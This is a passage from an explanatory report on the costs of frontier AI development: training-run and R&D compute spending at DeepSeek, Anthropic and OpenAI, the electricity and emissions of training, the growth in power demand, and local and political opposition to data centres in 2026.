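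DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and small experiments testing designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out staff costs and the cost of developing R1, a separate DeepSeek model whose output was used in V3's post-training. Because it is a rental price, it does not include the cost of buying the 2,048-chip cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. At an assumed $30,000 for each chip with its share of the server and network, the cluster would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the price of the run.

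If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, as Denain and Wu found they did at the other three companies, a $5.6 million run would suggest total R&D compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. The real figure might be lower if DeepSeek learned from its competitors which experiments it could skip, or higher if it tried more unusual designs.

OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 is about 900 times the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's final run. Much of that gap comes from comparing one run with a year of research on many models. The final run of GPT-4o is a better comparison, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model that DeepSeek tested its own against. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, that would cost between $14 million and $70 million, or about 2.5 to 13 times as much as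 DeepSeek's run. DeepSeek's advantage was still considerable, mainly because its run needed fewer operations, but it was roughly a hundred times smaller than the comparison with OpenAI's yearly budget suggests.

### What the companies' accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in October 2026, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers. It estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

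That $5.93 billion is the closest available figure for Anthropic's R&D compute, but Anthropic runs its computing as a single pool and does not publish the split between training and research. Some of the internal use may be ordinary office work. If final runs took the same share as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic would have spent between about $570 million and $1.3 billion on them in six months, spread over several models. That would be compatible with individual runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it does not show that any single run has reached the $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues forecast.

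Some reports on the following quarter mention $5 billion of computing costs, while Epoch AI gives the total, nearly $10 billion. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, which describes the updated prospectus of November 2026, reports $9.9 billion for all compute and infrastructure. This includes $5 billion for capacity that Anthropic secured through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year agreements.

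The nine-month accounts confirm The Tribune's total of $9.9 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports $18.808 billion of compute and infrastructure costs from January to September, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports $8.945 billion for the first six months. The difference, $9.863 billion, is the cost for July to September. Anthropic therefore spent more on computing in those three months than in the previous six.

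When a company pays a premium for chips it needs immediately, its costs also rise faster than the amount of computing it can do. A doubling of Anthropic's bill therefore doesn't mean that it did twice as much training, especially since the same bill covers serving a growing number of customers.

The prospectus provides a check on earlier estimates from press reports. Using leaked projections, Epoch AI had put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, a total of $6.8 billion, and warned that the estimates were somewhat speculative. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* gives $7.3 billion for all of the company's computing and infrastructure that year, based on The Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft. Epoch AI's total was therefore about 7% too low, a small error for figures of this kind, but the comparison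 cannot show whether it split the total correctly between research and inference.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 have leaked. Zitron (2026) first reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and says the Financial Times independently verified the documents. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs lists research and development costs of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. These totals presumably include researchers' pay as well as computing, so the 2024 figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for R&D compute alone.

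Payments to Microsoft, which provides much of OpenAI's cloud capacity, give a better idea of how much of the 2025 figure was spent on computing. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the $19.18 billion. This is probably a low estimate of R&D compute, because OpenAI also had other suppliers. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* puts OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft that year, for cloud services and R&D support, at about $17.2 billion.

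The latest OpenAI results are unaudited. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* describes documents that OpenAI showed to investors, with revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter, but Jin gives no separate figure for computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. The $50 billion would cover customers' requests as well as research, as Anthropic's totals do.

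| Company and period | What the figure covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | All compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | Draft prospectus, reported by the press |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | Updated prospectus |
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute | about $5 billion | Estimate from investor documents |
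| OpenAI, 2025 | All research and development | $19.18 billion | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | All operating costs, adjusted | about $20.9 billion | Calculated from unaudited results |

Net losses are a much worse guide to the cost of AI than any of these figures. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than five times what it spent on computing. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financial instruments as the company's valuation rose, not from spending on chips, electricity or staff. Its operating loss over the same period was $1.3 billion.

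Spending on computing has nevertheless grown very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it rises about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's came to only $433 million in the whole of 2023. These rates describe the budgets of whole companies. They resemble the 3.5-fold growth in the cost of final runs, but they also reflect new customers, additional products and the price of obtaining chips at short notice. (Contracts for future capacity are a separate matter again, since they pay for models that do not yet exist.)

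## How much electricity training uses

Training Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took about 310,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 240 times the estimate for GPT-3, but electricity was still a small part of the run's cost. Developers have more trouble getting enough electricity to one place at one time than paying for it.

### Power, energy and emissions

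Power is the rate at which a cluster draws electricity. Engineers measure it in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) for large clusters, and the grid has to be able to supply it at every moment. Energy is power multiplied by time, so it measures what a whole run consumes. A cluster drawing a steady 100 MW for 100 days uses

100 MW × 100 days × 24 hours = 240,000 MWh

or about 190 times the GPT-3 estimate.

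Real clusters do not draw power steadily. Epoch AI assumes that average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, so a cluster that peaks at 100 MW would use about 180,000 MWh in 100 days. The chips also work in step, so their power use drops together when they wait for data. Willison quotes Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, which describes instant changes of tens of megawatts. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second.

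The emissions from training a model depend on how much electricity it uses and how that electricity is generated. BLOOM, an open model from an international group of researchers, took 433 MWh to train, and OPT, a similar model from Meta, took 324 MWh. The paper *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BLOOM emitted 25 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and OPT 70 tonnes, because BLOOM's grid emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and OPT's emitted 231. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on a later family of Meta models, removes the effect of different grids by using 385 grams per kWh for every model. At that rate, BLOOM would have emitted about 167 tonnes and OPT about 125.

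Google's LaMDA took 13% more operations to train than GPT-3 but caused about a twentieth of the emissions. According to *LaMDA* (2022), LaMDA's training used about a third as much energy, and its electricity produced less than a seventh of the emissions per kWh. Cleaner electricity therefore explains more of the difference than more efficient hardware does.

Accounting rules can also change the emissions figure. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta reports 8,930 tonnes on a "location-based" measure, which uses the local grid's emissions, and zero on a "market-based" one, which accounts for the renewable energy Meta buys to match its use.

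### Estimates for models since GPT-3

Outsiders who know only the number of chip-hours usually estimate energy as

Energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × equipment overhead × building overhead

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 310,000 MWh of electricity. It starts with 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which draw at most 700 watts each, and assumes they averaged 75% of that. It multiplies by 2.03 to cover other hardware, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. This gives about 1.28 kWh per chip-hour and a total of about 315,000 MWh before rounding. The number of chip-hours is the weak point because Epoch AI inferred it largely from vague public statements by xAI. Any error in it changes the energy estimate by the same proportion.

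The figure per chip-hour is easier to check. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured chip power more than once a second during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main training run of the larger model used about 1.36 kWh per H100-hour, 6% more than in the Grok 4 calculation. The close match is partly luck. The chips drew about 650 watts on average, well above the 525 that Epoch AI assumes, but Morrison and colleagues used a lower factor for the other equipment, which offset most of the difference.

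Meta does not give an energy total for Llama 3.1 405B, but multiplying its 30.84 million chip-hours by the 700 watts it lists gives about 21,600 MWh. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open models, treats a chip's rated power as an upper bound on what it draws. But the estimate may be too low for the whole data centre, because the 700 watts covers only the chip. At 1.28 kWh per chip-hour, the total would be about 39,000 MWh.

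| Model | Energy for final training | Multiple of GPT-3's | Emissions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (2022) | 451 MWh | 0.35 | 25 tonnes | Developer's estimate, with chip power measured on an earlier model |
| BLOOM (2022) | 433 MWh | 0.34 | 25 tonnes | Developers' paper |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 21,600 MWh | 17 | 8,930 tonnes | Developer's chip-hours at rated chip power |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310,000 MWh | 240 | about 150,000 tonnes | Outside estimate |
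| Olmo 3, all versions (2025) | 1,947 MWh | 1.5 | 647 tonnes | Measured chip power with estimated overheads |

Newer models do not always need more energy to train. Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours, less than a quarter as many as Llama 3.1 405B, according to a copy of Meta's documentation in ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*. DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as many operations to train as GPT-3. If its chips drew as much power as H100s do in the Grok 4 calculation, training used roughly 3,600 MWh, less than three times as much as for GPT-3.

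Comparisons with everyday use depend on which energy is counted. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy for Grok 4's final training with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The town's figure includes its share of all the energy used in the American economy, such as fuel for cars and factories. The same energy would supply about 29,000 homes with electricity for a year, based on Ostrovsky's figure of 29 kWh a day for an average household.

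The table also leaves out experiments and failed runs. The whole Olmo 3 project used about 12,300 MWh, more than six times as much as its final runs. Final training's share varies widely between projects. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) reports that final training took 70% of the electricity for Noor, an Arabic language model. For BLOOM, it caused only 37% of the emissions from computing. Morrison and colleagues argue that development takes a growing share because developers have added more stages of training, each needing its own experiments.

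### How fast the power for one run is growing

The largest training runs drew about 100 to 150 MW in 2025, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, wrote with Epoch AI. GPT-4's cluster had drawn 22 MW about two years earlier. These figures are peak power for the whole data centre, including cooling.

EPRI explains the trend with a simple formula:

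Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, while each year runs get 26% longer and hardware does 40% more work per unit of energy, the power needed grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 a year. EPRI finds that power has historically grown about 2.2-fold a year. On the same assumptions, energy per run grows faster, at about 2.9-fold a year, because spreading the same compute over a longer run lowers the power needed but not the total energy.

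For the same number of chip-hours, a shorter training run draws more power. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take about 102 days on 100,000 chips, at an average of about 126 MW, or 51 days on 200,000 chips, at about 252 MW. xAI doubled its cluster to 200,000 chips in 2025, but EPRI notes that it is unclear how many xAI was using when it trained Grok 4.

EPRI projects that a single frontier training run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. The projections allow for power demand to grow faster than in the past because runs already last more than 100 days, and competition discourages companies from making them much longer. EPRI acknowledges that the formula's parts also affect one another. A company with more efficient chips might train a larger model rather than draw less power.

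Companies are already building sites on the scale projected for 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW for computing equipment in November 2026. Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. Cooling requires additional power. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any site but draws less power than New Carlisle, so its chips must do more work per watt.

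There is less evidence for 2030. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Growing from New Carlisle's present size to Fairwater's planned size would mean doubling in about 16 months. That is slower than the recent trend, in which the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Companies may announce larger sites or spread one training run over several. But a site's capacity is only the most power a run there could draw, since the owner may divide it among many jobs.

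### Why cheap electricity can still delay a cluster

Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up only 2% to 6% of development costs, because chips and researchers cost much more. An H100 that uses 1.28 kWh an hour costs 10 to 26 cents an hour to power at the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes, but about $2 an hour to rent.

Electricity is a small share of the cost of training, but it may still be hard to secure. A company can order more chips, but it can't use them until the site has a grid connection or generators large enough to run them. Cottier and colleagues warn that regulatory and logistical hurdles to securing power could become a bottleneck.

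Waiting for power is also more expensive than the electricity itself. At 10 cents per kWh, a one-gigawatt site running at full power would spend about $880 million a year on electricity. Such a site costs $38 billion to build. If half of that paid for hardware that loses 28% of its value a year, leaving the hardware idle for two months would cost about as much as a year of electricity. A developer therefore has good reason to choose a site where power is available soon, even if electricity costs more there.

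xAI did this in Memphis, where its cluster drew the equivalent of 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Ostrovsky reports that it brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days by installing gas turbines. The choice also affected emissions, since Epoch AI puts gas power at 490 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh.

The shortage is often of power at peak times rather than energy over the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could have 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. This is difficult in practice, particularly during training, which needs high, sustained power.

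### Training, inference and data centres as a whole

Published totals usually cover much more than AI training. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports that data centres use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, but that includes ordinary websites, storage and business software. The IEA's estimate that data centres cause less than 1% of global CO₂ emissions also includes these uses.

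Totals for AI alone still combine training with inference, and they are uncertain. EPRI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, while Epoch AI put the world total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of that year. By these estimates, the United States had only about a sixth of the world's AI capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Ostrovsky's statement that a large share is there. A few months' growth cannot explain much of the gap. Grok 4's final training used only about 0.1% of the energy that 30 GW of capacity would use in a year at full power.

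EPRI says that OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, says inference is the main source of operational emissions. Both may be accurate for different companies and periods. The balance between training and inference also depends on what users ask for. *Expert Assessment* cites measurements of about 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to GPT-4o and more than 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to some reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps. The energy used to train Grok 4 would power about 740 billion of the short queries or about 9 billion of the long ones.

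Training now includes a lot of work that resembles inference, because models generate answers during reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating these answers took 87% of the energy that Morrison and colleagues attribute to its reasoning training. The chips that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, so an estimate that assumed they ran at full rated power would have been far too high.

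### What developers do not disclose

An outsider calculating a training run's energy use and emissions needs the chip-hours, average power, overheads and location. Few developers publish all of these. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 models with at least 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 5.58% came with a figure for training emissions, 3.42% with the length of training and 1.03% with the region.

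Estimates of training emissions can be far off when the training location is unknown. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, whereas published figures were between 50 and 80, because it assumed the wrong training location and mix of electricity sources. Its estimate of 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4 is close to an earlier one of 12,000 to 15,000, but agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence than a measurement.

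Companies that publish figures often leave out essential information. Mistral, a French developer, reported emissions of 20,400 tonnes for training its models and 18 months of use, but did not publish the energy consumption, according to *Expert Assessment*. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, mrchrisadams publicly asked for an explanation of Meta's figures for Llama 3.1. Almost all reports omit the energy used for experiments and failed runs, and chip makers do not disclose the emissions from manufacturing their products.

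## What political cost means and who bears it

A company may have the money for a data centre and a supplier for its electricity, and still be unable to build because it needs other people's agreement. The political cost of a project is the consent, public money and political support that it uses up, as distinct from what its owner pays. It has four parts:

- *Permission* to use land, connect to the grid and draw water. Councils, regulators and grid operators grant it, and sometimes voters decide directly.
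- *Burdens moved to others*, such as higher electricity bills, noise and polluted air, which fall on neighbours and other electricity customers.
- *Public money*, in the form of tax exemptions, subsidies and guarantees.
- *Political support*, which a governor or president uses up by backing projects that voters dislike.

The definition of political cost has to include permission separately from higher bills for other people, because a project can be refused even if it doesn't raise anyone else's bills. For example, a town could turn down a data centre whose owner pays for every power line and power station it needs.

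People object to data centres for many reasons besides bills. Texans worry about noise, light, water pollution and how close the buildings are to their homes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that in local votes in November 2026, communities also cared about the size of sites, the loss of farmland and their own say in the decision. A company can pay for quieter fans, but it is harder to compensate residents who want to decide what companies build near them.

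Paying for its own power can even make a data centre less welcome. Many companies install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, which avoids raising electricity bills but pollutes the local air. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that 59 turbines without permits powered SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to nearby Memphis, where Black-led groups had challenged pollution from the company's data centre and the lack of public oversight.

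### Projects that communities have blocked

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security company, and sells reports on the subject, so it has some commercial interest in the risk looking large. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes the results of a separate count by Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news site Heatmap News.

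| Period | What the count covers | Value | Count and where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 projects delayed or cancelled | about $100 billion | Data Center Watch, in S&P Global |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed | about $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June 2026 | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion | Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware |
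| January to September 2026 | Projects cancelled after sustained opposition | at least $260 billion | Heatmap Pro, in Random Lengths News |

Heatmap Pro attributes about half of its $260 billion to July, August and September. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives only $64 billion of halted investment for the same three months. Totals are difficult to establish partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so any total depends on which projects researchers can estimate the value of.

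The totals also do not show that opposition caused each failure. A project with angry neighbours may collapse because it can't find a customer or a grid connection. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites an estimate that half the data centres due to start operating in 2026 will be late, and gives trouble getting electricity as a big reason, along with local resistance. The $260 billion can't be subtracted from the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year, because spending on the cancelled projects would have been spread over several years. The counts are good evidence that opposition has grown, but weak evidence of how much less computing there will be.

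### The two pauses in Texas

Texas matters more than any one town because it will have about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030, GLJ Research estimates. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to join the state's grid. Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, reports that ERCOT, the company that runs most of that grid, then delayed its first group study of large users. ERCOT also stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits as well.

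The regulator had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause on grid approvals. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. The first permit after the halt appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project in the far south of the state (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

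The queue is much larger than what companies are likely to build. Requests total 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and the chair of the utility commission has said that much of this demand will never materialise. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it excluded 302 GW from the study and provisionally placed 66 GW in the top tier. Developers sometimes file duplicate requests in several places, which a 2025 state law now requires them to disclose. A pause that removes such requests does the industry very little harm.

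Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to pause new data centres until the legislature passes stricter rules. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an analysis by the research firm Modo Energy, which found that about 25 GW of projects are already under construction, another 4.6 GW have permits, and 90 GW exist only as announcements or grid studies. A halt on new permits would leave nearly 30 GW free to continue, equal to about a third of the state's record demand. The pause could last several months, because the legislative session runs until May 2027.

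Other states have acted too. New York has its own moratorium, and Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres.

### Who pays for the grid

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on what the utility must build to serve it. For example, a utility with network costs of $100 million a year that sells 1 billion kWh a year needs to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another 500 million kWh a year and pays the same rate as everyone else.

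- If connecting it adds $20 million a year, the charge falls to 8 cents, because more customers share the old network.
- If it adds $80 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents.
- If the utility spends the $80 million and the data centre then closes, the remaining customers pay 18 cents.

Supporters of data centres mean the first outcome when they speak of shared grid investment. The utility Entergy Louisiana, for example, claims that Meta's payments for 7 GW of power will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy has an interest in the deal because it sells the power, and the savings depend on Meta remaining a customer for that long.

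AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that American utilities sought or obtained more than $34 billion of rate increases in the first nine months of 2025, over twice as much as a year earlier. Analysts attribute higher bills to several causes, including demand from data centres, modern equipment, and protection against storms and wildfires, so rising bills alone do not show that data centres are to blame. The link is more direct in Georgia, where Georgia Power plans to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, mainly for data centres. The company has also raised bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, but those increases are separate from the planned spending.

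Data centres can also raise bills by making electricity scarce. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years. Its July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of what it needed. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) attributes the shortfall largely to data centres and other large users. PJM proposed to fill it with contracts of up to 15 years, at an average price of no more than $555 per MW per day. Buying the full amount at that price would cost

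6,831 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.4 billion a year

or about $21 billion over 15 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, suspended the plan until February 2027, partly because PJM had not justified how it would divide the cost between areas. The amount is therefore clearer than who will pay it.

On 18 June FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to defend or change their rules for large users. The six grids serve 200 million Americans, according to POWER's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators* (2026). National Law Review's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders themselves changed no charges. All six operators have since proposed new rules, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares.

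The New England operator wants large users to pay for their own upgrades and to owe a fee if they leave, which would cover the case of a data centre that closes. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, would cap other customers' contribution to each connection at $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less. The cap is $25 million for any site above 50 MW, so other customers would contribute at most $25,000 per MW to a one-gigawatt site. These are still proposals, and they concern transmission, while state regulators continue to decide how households pay.

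Companies have also made promises that are not legally binding. Signatories of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, including the utilities Dominion Energy and Exelon, agreed to protect consumers from price rises caused by large users, according to *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026). The US Department of Energy cited the pledge when it urged PJM to revise its plan, and interprets it as covering new power stations as well as power lines. Including power stations matters because a data centre that pays only for its own line can still raise prices by competing with households for scarce electricity. Two days after the November elections, OpenAI published further commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

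### Tax exemptions, revenue and jobs

Governments often compete for data centres by offering tax breaks. A sales tax exemption can be expensive because chips and servers cost so much. If half of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site went on taxable equipment, an exemption from an assumed 5% sales tax would be worth $950 million, and the state would forgo more tax each time the owner replaced the chips. The state loses less if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, since it would then have collected nothing, so officials and critics can disagree about whether the same exemption is an investment or a gift.

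Political support for these exemptions has weakened. Ohio stopped considering new requests for them earlier this year. In Wisconsin, Governor-elect David Crowley supports abolishing the exemption, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

Supporters and critics of the campus that Oracle and others are building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, can both point to real effects. Oracle representatives say the project will bring 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year for the city, even after a tax reduction. The Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. Kern reports that the city's sales tax revenue was up 34% on the previous year through May, but that rents have risen by nearly 50%.

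For a city, $30 million a year is a substantial sum, but it is only about 0.1% of what a campus of Abilene's size would cost at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, so a developer could afford to offer much more. However, the benefits go to the council, which can spend the tax revenue, and to landlords, who collect higher rents, while tenants bear the burden of paying those rents.

People can also pay for public guarantees through their electricity bills. PJM's proposed 15-year contracts would assure power companies of an income before anyone knows how many of the planned data centres will open. If the demand did not appear, electricity customers would still have to pay. This is economically similar to a loan guarantee, although it would not appear in any government's budget.

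### What backing data centres costs politicians

Most Americans now oppose data centres near their homes. An August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research found 75% opposed, whereas opinion had been roughly even a year earlier. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, cites a Gallup figure of 70%. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, and 58% said they disliked politicians who supported building them nearby. The polls used different questions, but all found a clear majority.

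On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, by National Law Review's count. Other trackers list up to 47 measures. Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy group, calculate that 77% of 265,967 votes supported restrictions. These votes may not reflect national opinion, because such measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents are already organised.

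Few of the measures were outright bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six localities that voted to ban construction. Others adopted pauses of 180 days or capped the power of new sites, often at 25 MW. For frontier training, such a cap is almost a ban, since GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW and the largest sites now have around a gigawatt. Rules based on water may be easier to satisfy. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day. It would have allowed a project that drew public anger this year for using 29 million gallons over 15 months, an average of about 64,000 gallons a day.

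The wider election results are harder to interpret. Democrats took control of Congress and won at least five governorships from Republicans, including those of Texas and Georgia, where their candidates had campaigned partly on a moratorium. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support stronger regulation and 12 support bans or moratoria, according to a Data Center Watch tally in ABC News. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and a Marquette poll in Wisconsin in which data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The two results may be compatible, because many candidates blamed data centres for high electricity bills, and a voter worried about those bills could have counted them under either data centres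 or the cost of living.

Opposing data centres was evidently a safer political position than defending them. Crowley opposed a moratorium when his campaign began but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Abbott had welcomed data centres for years, and his pauses did not save him politically. Spending by the technology industry and its allies did not reverse the trend either, though an opposition group estimated in Capital B that they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

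President Trump still backs the data-centre build-out and has said that communities that reject it will end up "backwards and poor". His administration treats faster grid connections for AI data centres as a priority for the economy and national security, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says that moratoria would cost towns tax revenue and that data centres encourage domestic manufacturing.

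The security argument deserves some weight, because the whole country would benefit from data centres while the noise and pollution stay in one place. A town can vote sensibly in its own interest and still block something the country needs. But the argument supports building enough data centres somewhere in the country, and is no reason for any particular town to accept one without compensation. It also depends on how much the country gains from AI, and residents may doubt that it gains much.

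### Whether refusal stops a project

A developer can lose the consent it needs from other people, just as it can lose its lenders. Approved projects have some protection, since state law often lets an owner keep rights it has already obtained. The risk is greater for the next site, which a company at the frontier will need soon. The capacity of the largest site is doubling every ten months, so to keep pace a developer would have to ask for permission several times within one governor's term.

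Local refusal may only change where the company builds. HSBC analysts think data centres might move from Texas to other states, according to The Standard's *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. Goldman Sachs expects short-lived halts that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Developers can also bypass the grid. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarises an article by two economists, Makholm and Olive, who point to projects with their own power and expect companies to use the wide choice of locations and regulators. A site with its own gas supply avoids the queue for a grid connection, although it still needs land and permits.

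A company that moves a project loses money if it has already bought chips, because they sit unused until a building is ready. Restrictions may also benefit the owners of existing data centres, who face less competition and can charge higher rents. Stopping a large project, rather than delaying or diverting it, would require either refusals in most of the suitable places at about the same time or the withdrawal of the national government's support. Even then, the company could look for a site abroad.

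## Whether more capability needs more compute

The money, electricity and consent that large clusters require would matter much less if a developer could build equally capable AI with far less compute. The argument's first premise, that more capable AI needs more compute, rules this out. Its second premise is that small actors cannot afford that much compute. Both premises are well supported for the methods that companies use today, but much less well supported for methods that nobody has found yet.

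The history of the field favours the first premise. Sastry and colleagues cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. He observed that researchers had long tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but breakthroughs more often came from simple methods that could use more compute. Studies have since measured how much language models improve with extra compute.

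### Scaling laws

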